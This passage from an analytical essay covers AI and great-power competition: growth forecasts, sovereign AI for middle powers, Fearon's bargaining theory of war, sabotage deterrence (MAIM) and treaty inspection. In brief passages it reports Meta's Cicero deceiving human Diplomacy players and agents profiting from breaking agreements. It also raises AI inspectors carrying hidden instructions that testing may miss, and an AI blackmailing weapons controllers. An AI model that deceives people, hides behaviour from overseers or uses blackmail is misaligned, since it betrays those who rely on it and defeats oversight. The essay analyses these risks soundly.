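All of these scenarios depend on growth far faster than any on record, which many economists do not expect. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points to growth over a decade. William Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that runaway growth was not imminent, though it was possible in the longer run. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones pointed out that even if AI sharply increased innovation, any stage of research that still needed people could hold back the rest.

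Much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Sytsma (2025) illustrates this in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, by simulating two economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people to work and do research. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people entirely, and the economy can add more agents by buying computing power. Sytsma ran the model many times, varying assumptions such as how much work one agent does (one to ten times as much as a person) and the share of national output spent on computing (0.3% to 10%).

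Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. The median difference was 2.6 points, and Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs. The report variously describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's.

Those multiples are higher than a typical run would produce. Over twenty years, a steady gap of 3.8 points makes an economy roughly twice as large, and one of 2.6 points about two thirds larger. The average is higher because growth exploded in a few runs, some of which left Agent World at least thousands of times larger. This happened where AI did nearly all the research. Economies in which agents made up more than 90% of researchers were growing over 15 points a year faster by 2045, while a share of 10% to 50% brought only small gains.

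Sytsma's results give a rough idea of how much a country might gain from a lead in AI, although they compare two kinds of AI rather than two countries. Suppose the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, used agents while every other country used only tools, and growth was otherwise equal. The median gap would raise the American share to about 36% by 2045. The 3.6-fold multiple would raise it to about 55%, just past the point at which Davidson's argument begins to apply. These estimates are generous because the simulation assumes that developers solve the safety problems and that nobody resists the change, and because other countries would be unlikely to go twenty years without agents.

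Neither the modest nor the explosive forecasts deserve much confidence. Acemoglu's estimate is close to the result of RAND's model for AI as a tool, so it is a poor guide to a world in which AI replaces researchers. But having AI agents do most of a laboratory's coding is still some way from having an economy that builds its own workers. The balance between countries may also depend more on which country puts AI to work across its economy than on which builds the smartest model first, as Sebastian Mallaby argues in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026).

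Growth is also only one of the things that could decide who gains. Another RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), describes eight possible futures, which differ mainly in how centralised AGI development is and who benefits. In some the United States comes out ahead, in some its rivals do, and in some neither does. Davidson's scenario, in which the leading country blocks copying and controls its companies, is at the centralised end of that range. If many countries and companies developed AGI at about the same time, it would be hard for any one country to gain the lead his argument starts from.

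### Whether the leader could afford its lead

The historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, draw a different lesson from past great powers. Their October 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* describes the United States and China as empires of a new kind, whose control of chips, models and capital makes other countries depend on them. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarises their warning that empires fall more often because defending what they hold uses up their money, the consent of their subjects or the loyalty of their elites than because an outside enemy conquers them.

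Britain is the essay's main example. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete, which let Germany compete almost from a level start. According to Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), which translates part of the essay into Chinese, the arms race that followed nearly doubled British naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as the government began paying old-age pensions. After two world wars, debt forced Britain to sell imperial assets while it built a welfare state at home.

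From this they argue that a great power can have any two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare, but can hardly sustain all three. They note that in 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. Each AI empire also lacks something the other has. The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has ample power and factories but not the most advanced chips. They think the winner may be whichever country can keep paying for the race.

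Andrew Watt, a commentator on European economics, objects that the essay confuses money with real resources. A government that borrows in its own currency can always pay its debts, so interest is a manageable problem. This weakens the comparison with Britain, which owed much of its post-war debt in dollars. But a government can't print electricity or engineers. If data centres, warships and hospitals all need the same ones, the government still faces the trilemma, but over real resources instead of money.

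The *Dreadnought* is the more useful part of the comparison because it shows how a leader's own invention can erase its lead. Something similar happens when last year's best AI model becomes cheap enough for anyone to run. The money spent on it bought a short lead, and the next model requires more money.

Overreach and explosive growth can't both dominate for long. If the American economy began to double every year, its present debts would soon look trivial, and it could afford pensions, warships and data centres together. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt describe a world where AI is very expensive and pays off slowly. Both arguments could still apply in turn, since a country has to build the data centres before the growth arrives, and it might run out of money or public patience first. In early June, Ferguson (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the only constraints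 on the race were financial and physical, because nobody was meaningfully regulating it. Ten days later the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, so politics can evidently slow a leader as well.

### Size and domination

A country with an enormous economy would not automatically dominate the others. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and perhaps a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either government, because both have nuclear weapons. To dominate the world, the leading country would have to use its wealth to develop a way to find and destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons, or to survive their use. It would also have to do so without frightening those rivals into attacking first.

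A leading country might also choose not to take anyone's territory. If it produced 90% of the world's output but left other governments in place, the United Nations would keep all its members. Those countries would still have their own flags and courts, but very little bargaining power. This would be the largest shift of power in the history of the modern state system, but the world would still be divided into separate states. That would change only if the leading country took over final authority from the others, as Qin did, and in effect became a world government.

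## States that depend on other countries' AI

Many governments already depend on foreign AI, and most will long before any one economy outgrows the rest. American companies make the most powerful models, and the United States and China have a large share of the world's top AI researchers and computing power.

Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes what this dependence could look like in Latin America. A country might use a foreign cloud company's AI to run its power grid, its ports or its soybean supply chain. The system would save money and reduce emissions, but its data and advice would come from servers under foreign law. A diplomatic or commercial dispute could interrupt the service and delay food exports.

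### Four possible worlds

The right response for a middle power, meaning a country with real wealth or influence other than the United States or China, depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) reduce this to two variables: how fast the best models improve, and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

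In "Chokepoint World", AI advances quickly, and one or a few companies hold a large lead with systems that others can't easily copy. The gains come from huge amounts of computing power, and developers have learned to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and its security agencies push to restrict the best models. Allied governments may negotiate access for some of their agencies, but the public gets little access.

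The June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's best models briefly showed what this dependence looks like. It came less than two weeks after the company announced that it was extending Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries.

The names of the other three worlds suggest which of the remaining combinations each one fits. The likely winners and sensible strategies follow from the two variables.

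| World | Progress | Gap | Likely winners | Sensible strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The leading country, and suppliers it can't replace | Control something the leader needs, and trade it for access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Countries that reorganise their economies quickly | Adopt AI everywhere, and change laws and training to suit |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The leader's closest allies | Negotiate for better access, and use the time to build |
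| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Countries that apply cheap models well | Buy or download models, and invest in skills |

The speed of AI progress and the size of the leader's advantage are linked. If progress comes mainly from computing power, it will tend to be fast and to favour the leader, so the worst combination for most middle powers is also a likely one. At the end of 2026, progress is fast and the gap between released models is modest, which is closest to the Transform or Die scenario.

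India has to choose an AI strategy without knowing how fast AI will advance or how far open models will lag behind the best ones. Its government has put about $1.14 billion into the IndiaAI Mission, which pays for shared computing power and supports tools such as Sarvam AI's language model and Bhashini, a translation platform. If the gap between open models and the best ones stays small, this is a good use of a small budget, because India can adapt open models to its own languages and deliver them through digital identity and payment systems that hundreds of millions of people already use. Fast progress would make this work urgent, because India's software-services industry employs more than five million people and sells much of the work that AI agents now do.

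If the gap widens, India will have to bargain for access to foreign models. It has a huge market and many engineers, but nothing as hard to replace as Taiwan's chip factories. A wider gap would also make an Indian frontier model both more valuable and harder to afford. Investments like electricity, skilled staff and data centres that can run whatever model India can get are the safest, because they help whether or not the gap widens.

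### What "sovereign AI" secures

Governments that want to depend less on other countries' AI usually call their plans "sovereign AI". According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, sovereign AI has gone from a niche concern to a widely shared priority, but people mean different things by it. Nvidia defines it as a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its interests, which a country could do with rented models. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, benefits from its stricter definition because countries that want their own infrastructure need chips.

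Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, divide it into data, computing power, models and norms. Control of each one protects against something different.

| What the country controls | What this secures | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored at home | Local courts and regulators can reach it | A foreign company may still manage it, under its own country's laws |
| Data centres and chips | Systems keep running if a foreign cloud company closes an account | Replacement chips, which mostly come from American designers and Asian factories |
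| Models | Nobody abroad can switch off the country's own copy | The model falls behind without constant retraining |
| Rules and norms | Foreign suppliers must meet local standards | Suppliers may leave the market |

Storing data at home only partly protects a country that relies on foreign cloud companies. Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in a "European Sovereign Cloud" that keeps customers' data inside the EU, but Amazon is still subject to American law. France's digital minister has criticised such partnerships as "sovereignty-washing". Cloud companies can also cut off a government themselves. Yew and colleagues note that Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to one of its services in 2025.

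A country can lose control of a model it trained at home if foreign firms supply the updates and monitoring. Singh and Sengupta find that India has a foothold in data, computing power and norms but much less control over models.

Their mathematical model of the choice gives a country a score from 0 to 1 for its capacity in each area. Control over models depends partly on the product of the scores for data and computing power, which is 0.09 for a country that scores 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.25 for one that scores 0.5 on both. They therefore advise India to invest in data and computing power together.

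The model also includes openness to foreign technology, O, which runs from 0 (isolation) to 1. Its benefit, g ln(1 + kO), grows more slowly as O rises, while its risk, pO, grows at a steady rate. If α is the weight a country gives to control and λ is its sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness is O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, provided this lies between 0 and 1. For many values of the constants, the best level is partial openness, which the paper calls "managed interdependence".

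The assumption that risk rises at a steady rate with dependence is doubtful. A country that buys all its AI from one foreign supplier probably faces much more than twice the risk of one that buys half its AI there. Singh and Sengupta say they chose a straight line for simplicity and that a steeper curve would also work.

### What the money can buy

The EU's main answer to its dependence on foreign AI is seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres. At a meeting in Dublin in November, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen put their cost at about €30 billion and the cost of Europe's wider technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026).

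Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) contrasts more than $700 billion of capital spending by American companies this year with national projects in the low billions. At that rate, the companies spend as much as the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget in about 14 hours. The seven gigafactories together would cost about 5% of the companies' annual spending.

This somewhat exaggerates Europe's disadvantage, because American companies build data centres to serve customers worldwide. A gigafactory costing a little over €4 billion could run strong models for ministries and hospitals, and could retrain open models for European factories. The price of a given level of AI ability also falls so quickly that staying a year behind the leaders costs far less than matching them. But €30 billion spread over seven sites won't keep Europe level with several companies that each spend more than that every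 year.

The Gulf states have more money to spend per person. Saudi Arabia has set up Humain, a state-backed company, to build Arabic models. The United Arab Emirates wants to have the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, using a sovereign cloud it is developing with Microsoft. Chatham House describes partnerships like this as alignment with a superpower. They give a country the best technology quickly, and they can be the most rational choice for one that faces serious security threats or has few engineers. But the country may have to adopt its partner's standards, and it has few options if the partner's priorities change. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China either.

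Fear of dependence may also make states stronger at home. *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) adapts Tilly's account of how war built states, with competition over AI as the outside pressure. Wang argues that governments that see a sharper rivalry invest more in their ability to raise money, direct industry, provide services and gather information. The examples are the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. All four had already strengthened these capacities, so the study can't show how often governments feel the same pressure and do nothing.

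### The precedent of oil

Yew and colleagues compare sovereign AI with the struggle over Middle Eastern oil. In the early twentieth century, British and American companies held concessions, which gave them exclusive rights to the oil under a territory in return for royalties. Complicated formulas determined Iran's royalties, and arguments about them drew attention away from British control of the oil. Some largely foreign companies also took local names, such as the Iraq Petroleum Company.

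Iran nationalised its oil in 1951. A British-led boycott stopped most of its oil exports, and in 1953 British and American intelligence helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Foreign companies then returned as a consortium that shared the profits equally with Iran.

Oil-producing countries did much better in the 1970s, when many of them acted at around the same time and demand was high. They won most of the revenue and gained the power to decide how much oil to pump. Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil, in stages between 1973 and 1980.

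Nationalisation did not give producers the companies' expertise, because the companies had trained local workers mainly to operate equipment and kept engineering and research abroad. Buyers also kept some power. High prices encouraged them to save energy and to drill in Alaska and the North Sea, and the oil price collapsed in 1986.

Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in programmes that teach people AI skills. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, but people who know only one company's tools can't easily switch to another's. Nvidia's NeMo software is open source, but using it in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 a year per graphics processor. They suggest measuring how much independent skill a country gains from a deal. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, already scores its suppliers on local training, research and salaries.

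The comparison with oil companies is limited because they came to take something the country owned, whereas AI companies mostly come to sell. Most countries are therefore more like oil importers than oil producers. Yew and colleagues accept this difference but argue that AI companies also extract value, through data and cheap labour. For example, the data company Scale paid people $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language.

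A bigger difference from oil is that AI can be copied. An importer can store only so much oil, but a country that downloads an open model can run it for as long as its computers last, even under an embargo. This gives dependent countries a protection that oil importers never had. Models also go out of date, unlike oil in the ground, so a government would gain much less from nationalising AI than governments did from nationalising oil. If it seized a foreign-owned data centre, it would get ageing chips and perhaps one model, but not next year's model.

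### Supply chains as leverage

Like oil fields, the machines and factories that make chips exist in only a few countries and can't be downloaded. Winter-Levy thinks such chokepoints would be valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s is one of the paper's examples of a big bet that paid off. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommends looking more widely, for any sector that AI progress depends on to have effects in the real world.

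Chokepoints are powerful but slow to take effect. If the Dutch company ASML stopped selling its machines, existing factories would keep making chips, at least until they needed its spare parts and engineers. By contrast, the American government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in one evening. It could also answer a Dutch embargo with tariffs, or block the American parts that ASML needs, such as the light source for its most advanced machines. So far the Netherlands has mostly used its position to help the United States, by keeping those machines out of China.

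Forethought suggests that countries without a chokepoint could secure access to AI by hosting data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access, becoming customers too valuable to lose, or buying shares in the companies. But a company's guarantee does not bind its government, and Anthropic, for example, could not have honoured one in June.

*"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that this kind of leverage is a trap, because tying European industry to American AI companies would leave it even more dependent on them. Whether it would depends largely on the contracts. If a German machine builder keeps its own data and can change models within a month, its AI supplier is useful to it, but if changing would take three years, the supplier can set the terms.

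### The cost of adopting late

Avoiding foreign AI also has a downside, which could be largest in poorer countries. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) tries to estimate its size. In its model, AI speeds up growth in the leading economies, and poorer countries receive the same boost years later.

Low wages are one reason for the delay. Suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but loses $48,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. Poorer countries also pay higher interest and have less reliable electricity, which adds to the delay.

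*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026), the model's technical note, converts these disadvantages into a lag in years. The lag is h × log₂(R), where h is the time machine costs take to halve and R is how many times higher the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poorer country. If machine costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times higher, the lag is about ten years.

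In the central scenario, yearly growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% over 15 years, and poorer countries follow ten years behind. After 25 years, average income in the poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag, because they have missed the equivalent of ten years of growth at an extra 16 percentage points, and e^(0.16 × 10) is about 5. Each year cut from the lag would be worth about $42.6 trillion in present value, more than a third of the world's current annual output.

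These countries would still get much richer. The note's equations imply that average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China would rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 with the lag and about $108,000 without it.

The same equations show how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Share of remaining human work that machines take over | Lag | Final income without the lag, as a multiple of income with it |
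|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 years | 5.0 |
| 100% | 5 years | 2.2 |
| 75% | 10 years | 2.7 |
| 50% | 10 years | 1.8 |

The 18% figure comes from a theoretical model of full automation and assumes robots that can do most physical work. The central scenario therefore describes what could happen if AI transforms the economy, with little indication of how likely that is. Assuming a fixed lag may also be too optimistic. Britain was about five times as rich as Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as rich today. But AI might shorten the lag by supplying expertise that poorer countries lack.

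A government that kept out foreign models until it had its own could lengthen the lag and lose far more than it gained in independence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adopting AI, which is a different goal from building it. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, finds that African developers choose models for affordability, access and agency. A cheap open model that they can run and modify themselves does well on all three, wherever it comes from.

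### Independence without self-sufficiency

Small countries have long relied on others for essentials and remained states. Iceland has no army, and Luxembourg imports most of its energy. Ecuador adopted the US dollar in 2000, yet in 2009 it made American forces leave their air base at Manta. Iceland won a dispute with Britain over fishing waters in the 1970s, partly because it could threaten to close a NATO base.

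Panama, which also used the dollar, fared worse. In 1988 the United States froze Panamanian funds to force out the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega. Banks closed for weeks and the economy shrank sharply, but Noriega held on until American troops invaded the next year. Even after the invasion, Panama remained a state. In Krasner's terms, dependence threatens a country's freedom from outside authority much more than its legal recognition.

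Relying on foreign AI could affect more of a government's decisions than relying on a foreign currency does. Ecuador can't set its own interest rates because it uses the US dollar, but the dollar doesn't determine how its judges decide cases. A foreign model used to draft laws, assess benefit claims and identify military targets would influence all of those decisions, and officials might not notice if its developer changed how it answered. The country could remain legally independent while people abroad determined much of what its government did.

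A government's remaining independence depends on whether it could stop using the foreign model. A government that keeps a reasonably good open model on its own computers, and staff who can work without the foreign one, could lose its supplier and get by with slower service for a few months.

This favours a narrower kind of sovereign AI than most governments are pursuing. Courts, benefit offices and armed forces could run on models that the government holds and tests itself, even if these are a year behind the best. Farms and factories could use whatever works best. A small country could afford that, though its armed forces would take a real risk by using older models against an enemy with the newest ones.

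## War, treaties and trust between states when power shifts fast

A government whose rival is pulling ahead in AI may be tempted to attack while it still has a chance of winning. The temptation depends partly on how large the lead could grow and partly on whether the two governments can make a deal they both trust.

### Why governments fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that disagree can usually both do better by settling. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war with B over a province worth 1, and each side's losses from fighting would be worth 0.1. On average, war would leave A with 0.5 and B with 0.3. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the province is therefore better for both than fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) identifies two main obstacles that stop governments from finding such a division.

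One cause of war is private information. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better spies and knew how far its own army had improved. But it could not use this knowledge to win concessions over Korea and Manchuria, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and proving it would have given away the plan of attack. Russia made no real compromise, and Japan went to war. AI could make such misjudgements more common, because companies keep some of their best models to themselves and a government that demonstrates a new cyberweapon helps its rival to defend against it.

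The other obstacle arises when one government is about to become stronger and cannot credibly promise how it will behave afterwards. This can cause a war even if both governments know everything about each other.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose states A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of four periods. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in every remaining period, and each side suffers a one-time loss of 0.1. B has a 0.4 chance of winning now, but only a 0.1 chance from the second period on.

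If B attacks at once, it can expect 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits until the second period to fight, it can expect only 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A knows this, so from the second period on it will leave B no more than 0.2 in total. Even if A gives B the entire prize in the first period, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to B, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from attacking at once, so B attacks.

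War leaves both sides worse off than a binding agreement would. A can expect 2.3 from the war, but if it could bind itself to give B 0.4 in every period, A would get 2.4 and B would get 1.6. Once the second period began, however, A could cut B's remaining share from 1.2 to 0.2, and B could not stop it. B has to assume that A will do so, however sincere A is today. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it would otherwise have to accept such a bad peace, not because it expects A to attack later.

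The speed of the change matters as much as its size. In the table's second case, B ends up as weak as in the first, but declines in steps.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall: B's chance of winning | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| The most A can credibly offer B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Gradual fall: B's chance of winning | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
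| Enough to keep B from attacking | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 |

If B's power falls gradually, B can still threaten to fight in the second and third periods, so A has a reason to keep paying it. Peace therefore holds without a binding promise from A.

Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods. Each later period counts for a fraction δ of the one before, and B attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift and c is B's cost of war. If δ is 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, B attacks when it expects A's chance to rise from 0.6 to more than about 0.67, compared with more than 0.8 in the four-period example. A smaller shift is enough to make B fight when it expects to live with the result for longer, which is worrying if a lead in AI could become permanent.

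Germany in 1914 is Fearon's main historical case. Its leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the First World War by itself, because they hoped at first that Russia would back down.

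A rising state can make itself easier to trust by giving its rival more of the prize early. If B took the whole prize in the first period and 0.2 in each later one, it would still get 1.6, but A would gain only 0.4 by breaking its word in the second period, compared with 1.0 under the even split. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take some too, a practice they called compensation. A country leading in AI could similarly give a nervous rival chips or shares in its companies now, which the rival would value more than a promise to share the benefits later.

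### Whether AI would shift power that far

An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory of war to a race for superintelligence. It finds a significant risk that states would go to war before any of them built it, mostly because no state could credibly promise not to use it against the others.

Fearon himself expects AI to shift power much less, at least between countries with nuclear weapons. He explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

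To dominate a nuclear rival, even a country with AGI would have to destroy the rival's weapons or survive their use, and Fearon doubts that any amount of intelligence would let it do either reliably. The attacker would need to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to work the first time, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. The defender could add decoys or choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

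In the example, nuclear weapons keep B's bargaining power from collapsing and make war far more damaging. Even facing a sudden collapse, B would prefer peace if its losses from war were at least 0.6, and any country's losses from a nuclear war would be much greater than that. Fearon concludes that the fear of coming second does not justify a preventive attack or an all-out arms race.

This argument is persuasive about the United States, China and Russia, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AGI could help an attacker take territory from countries without them. He also admits that he does not know what a government could do about an AI that brainwashed or blackmailed the people who control the government's weapons. An AI could blackmail them without superhuman abilities.

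Leaders also act on what they believe, whether or not Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, advises the United States not to oversell AGI's potential military benefits, since a frightened rival might strike. He concedes that officials have less influence over these beliefs than companies do, and companies have reasons to impress investors. But China might not want to strike if it expected to copy American advances and put them to use faster than the United States.

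Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far ahead anyone else is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because competition already leads developers to cut corners on safety and security. Fearon's theory suggests another problem with Kreps's proposal. Openness would reduce private information, but speed would make a gradual shift in power sudden, and in the worked example a sudden shift was enough to start a war between states that had no secrets from each other.

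### Peace through threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping the peace through threats of sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction." Any country that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to wreck the project before it was finished. Rivals would have a reason to do so whether they thought the project would succeed or feared that its builders would lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way and need no treaty to do so.

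The rivals could escalate in steps. They might begin by spying on a developer's messages, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could openly attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. Defence would be difficult because putting a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a disloyal employee could still sabotage it. The paper recommends that governments try to prevent a wider war by agreeing on what each step means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer chatbots.

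In Fearon's terms, the threat of sabotage replaces the credible promise that A cannot make, because B does not have to trust A later if it can still stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this works only if each side can see what the other is building and damage it.

Neither ability is certain to last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security, some of it provided by AI, may make secret sabotage and cyberattacks impractical. Missiles would then be the only option left, making the arrangement dangerously unstable. A government that saw its other options disappearing would also have a reason to use them early, the same preventive motive that MAIM is supposed to remove.

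Governments might also disagree about when to act. A bid for AI dominance may be harder to recognise than a nuclear launch, because it might consist of thousands of ordinary experiments at a company that also sells coding tools. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting clear thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no tidy solution. A rival may wait too long for proof or attack a harmless project on suspicion.

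Past sabotage of nuclear programmes has mostly just delayed them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied attacks on Germany's programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost, and North Korea built its bomb. A delay of a few months could matter more in AI, where the leaders may be only months apart, but rivals would have to keep causing delays indefinitely.

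Another weakness of MAIM, perhaps the most serious, is that sabotage does little harm to the state that carries it out. In the worked example, peace would hold if war did 0.6 of damage to B, but an untraceable cyberattack does the attacker almost no harm. Mueller notes that it is hard to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. MAIM therefore seems more believable as a warning about how governments might behave than as a basis for stable peace. Hendrycks and colleagues also intend the standoff to be temporary, and hope it will push governments towards inspections.

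### Why AI is hard to inspect

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to detect cheating. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House volume, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike, so inspectors need deep access to tell them apart. But AI is built into so many other systems that such access would expose a country's other military and industrial secrets. Inspecting a nuclear reactor, by contrast, reveals little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

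The problem arises even when the inspector is friendly. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then, to keep secrets from other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them. A Chinese inspector at an American laboratory would presumably see far less, and the Chinese government would have less reason to accept a summary.

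Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of trying to control AI itself. They point out that governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while the space rockets still stood above ground. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military AI to run on separate hardware or carry a digital watermark. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets.

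However, a government that wanted to cheat would leave the watermark out, so it identifies only systems whose owners are honest about them. The scheme also doesn't cover models that speed up AI research, which are civilian products by any ordinary definition but could still transform the balance of power. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that such a cartel is possible only if a secret lead would be short and would not bring a large advantage. Fearon's problem of promises is also mild under those conditions, so governments would have the least need for the cartel in the situations where it would work best.

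### Machines as inspectors, negotiators and enforcers

AI could study satellite pictures, electricity use and shipping records on a scale that no human staff could match. But finding suspicious sites is easier than proving that they break a treaty. If a system monitored 10,000 large buildings, ten of which hid illegal data centres, and classified each building correctly 99% of the time, it would probably flag all ten, along with about 100 innocent ones. Someone would then have to go inside the flagged buildings to tell which were illegal.

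Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sending in an AI for this too, though they describe the idea as speculative. Like the monitoring bots that Hope and Ludlow imagine, it would report only whether a data centre was building a forbidden kind of model. The two governments could erase the AI after each visit so that it kept no trade secrets, which a human inspector could not forget.

As with those bots, both sides would have to trust the AI inspector. The host would fear that the inspector had hidden instructions to smuggle out secrets, and the visitor would fear that the host had found a way to fool the inspector. They could build and test it together, but testing does not reliably reveal hidden behaviour in a large model. A simple program that checks a few agreed facts might be less capable but easier to trust.

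The best-known experiments on AI negotiators use Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. In 2022 Meta entered a system called Cicero in 40 online games against people, most of whom did not know they were playing a machine. Cicero exchanged messages with them in ordinary English, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It also deceived people, in one case promising to protect England while planning an attack with Germany.

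A DeepMind experiment with the same game, also from 2022, let AI players agree on joint moves. Players that could make agreements beat those that could not, but players that broke agreements did better still. Cheating helped much less when the researchers made the other players punish it. This supports Fearon's theory, because the cheats did better by exploiting promises, not by negotiating more cleverly. AI negotiators might help governments find a deal that human diplomats had missed, but they would not make a rising power keep it. A board game also doesn't show how governments would treat a machine's advice when millions of lives depended on it.

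If a smart contract could enforce a treaty, states would not have to rely on each other's promises. In the worked example, A could lock up a deposit that would go to B if A broke the agreement. Under the early-payment plan, a deposit worth a little over 0.4 would be enough. But if A became strong enough to take the deposit back, B would be no safer than before.

A joint off-switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention briefly, might be harder to escape. If B could shut down some of A's most powerful data centres, B would keep a threat that did not depend on A's goodwill. This would work only if the switch were built into the chips and A could not replace them quickly. A might also fear that B would use the switch in a trade dispute, or that a hacker would trigger it. Each government would also have to accept foreign control over industry on its own soil, a much larger exception to non-intervention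 than most treaties require.

### How much a cheat would need to hide

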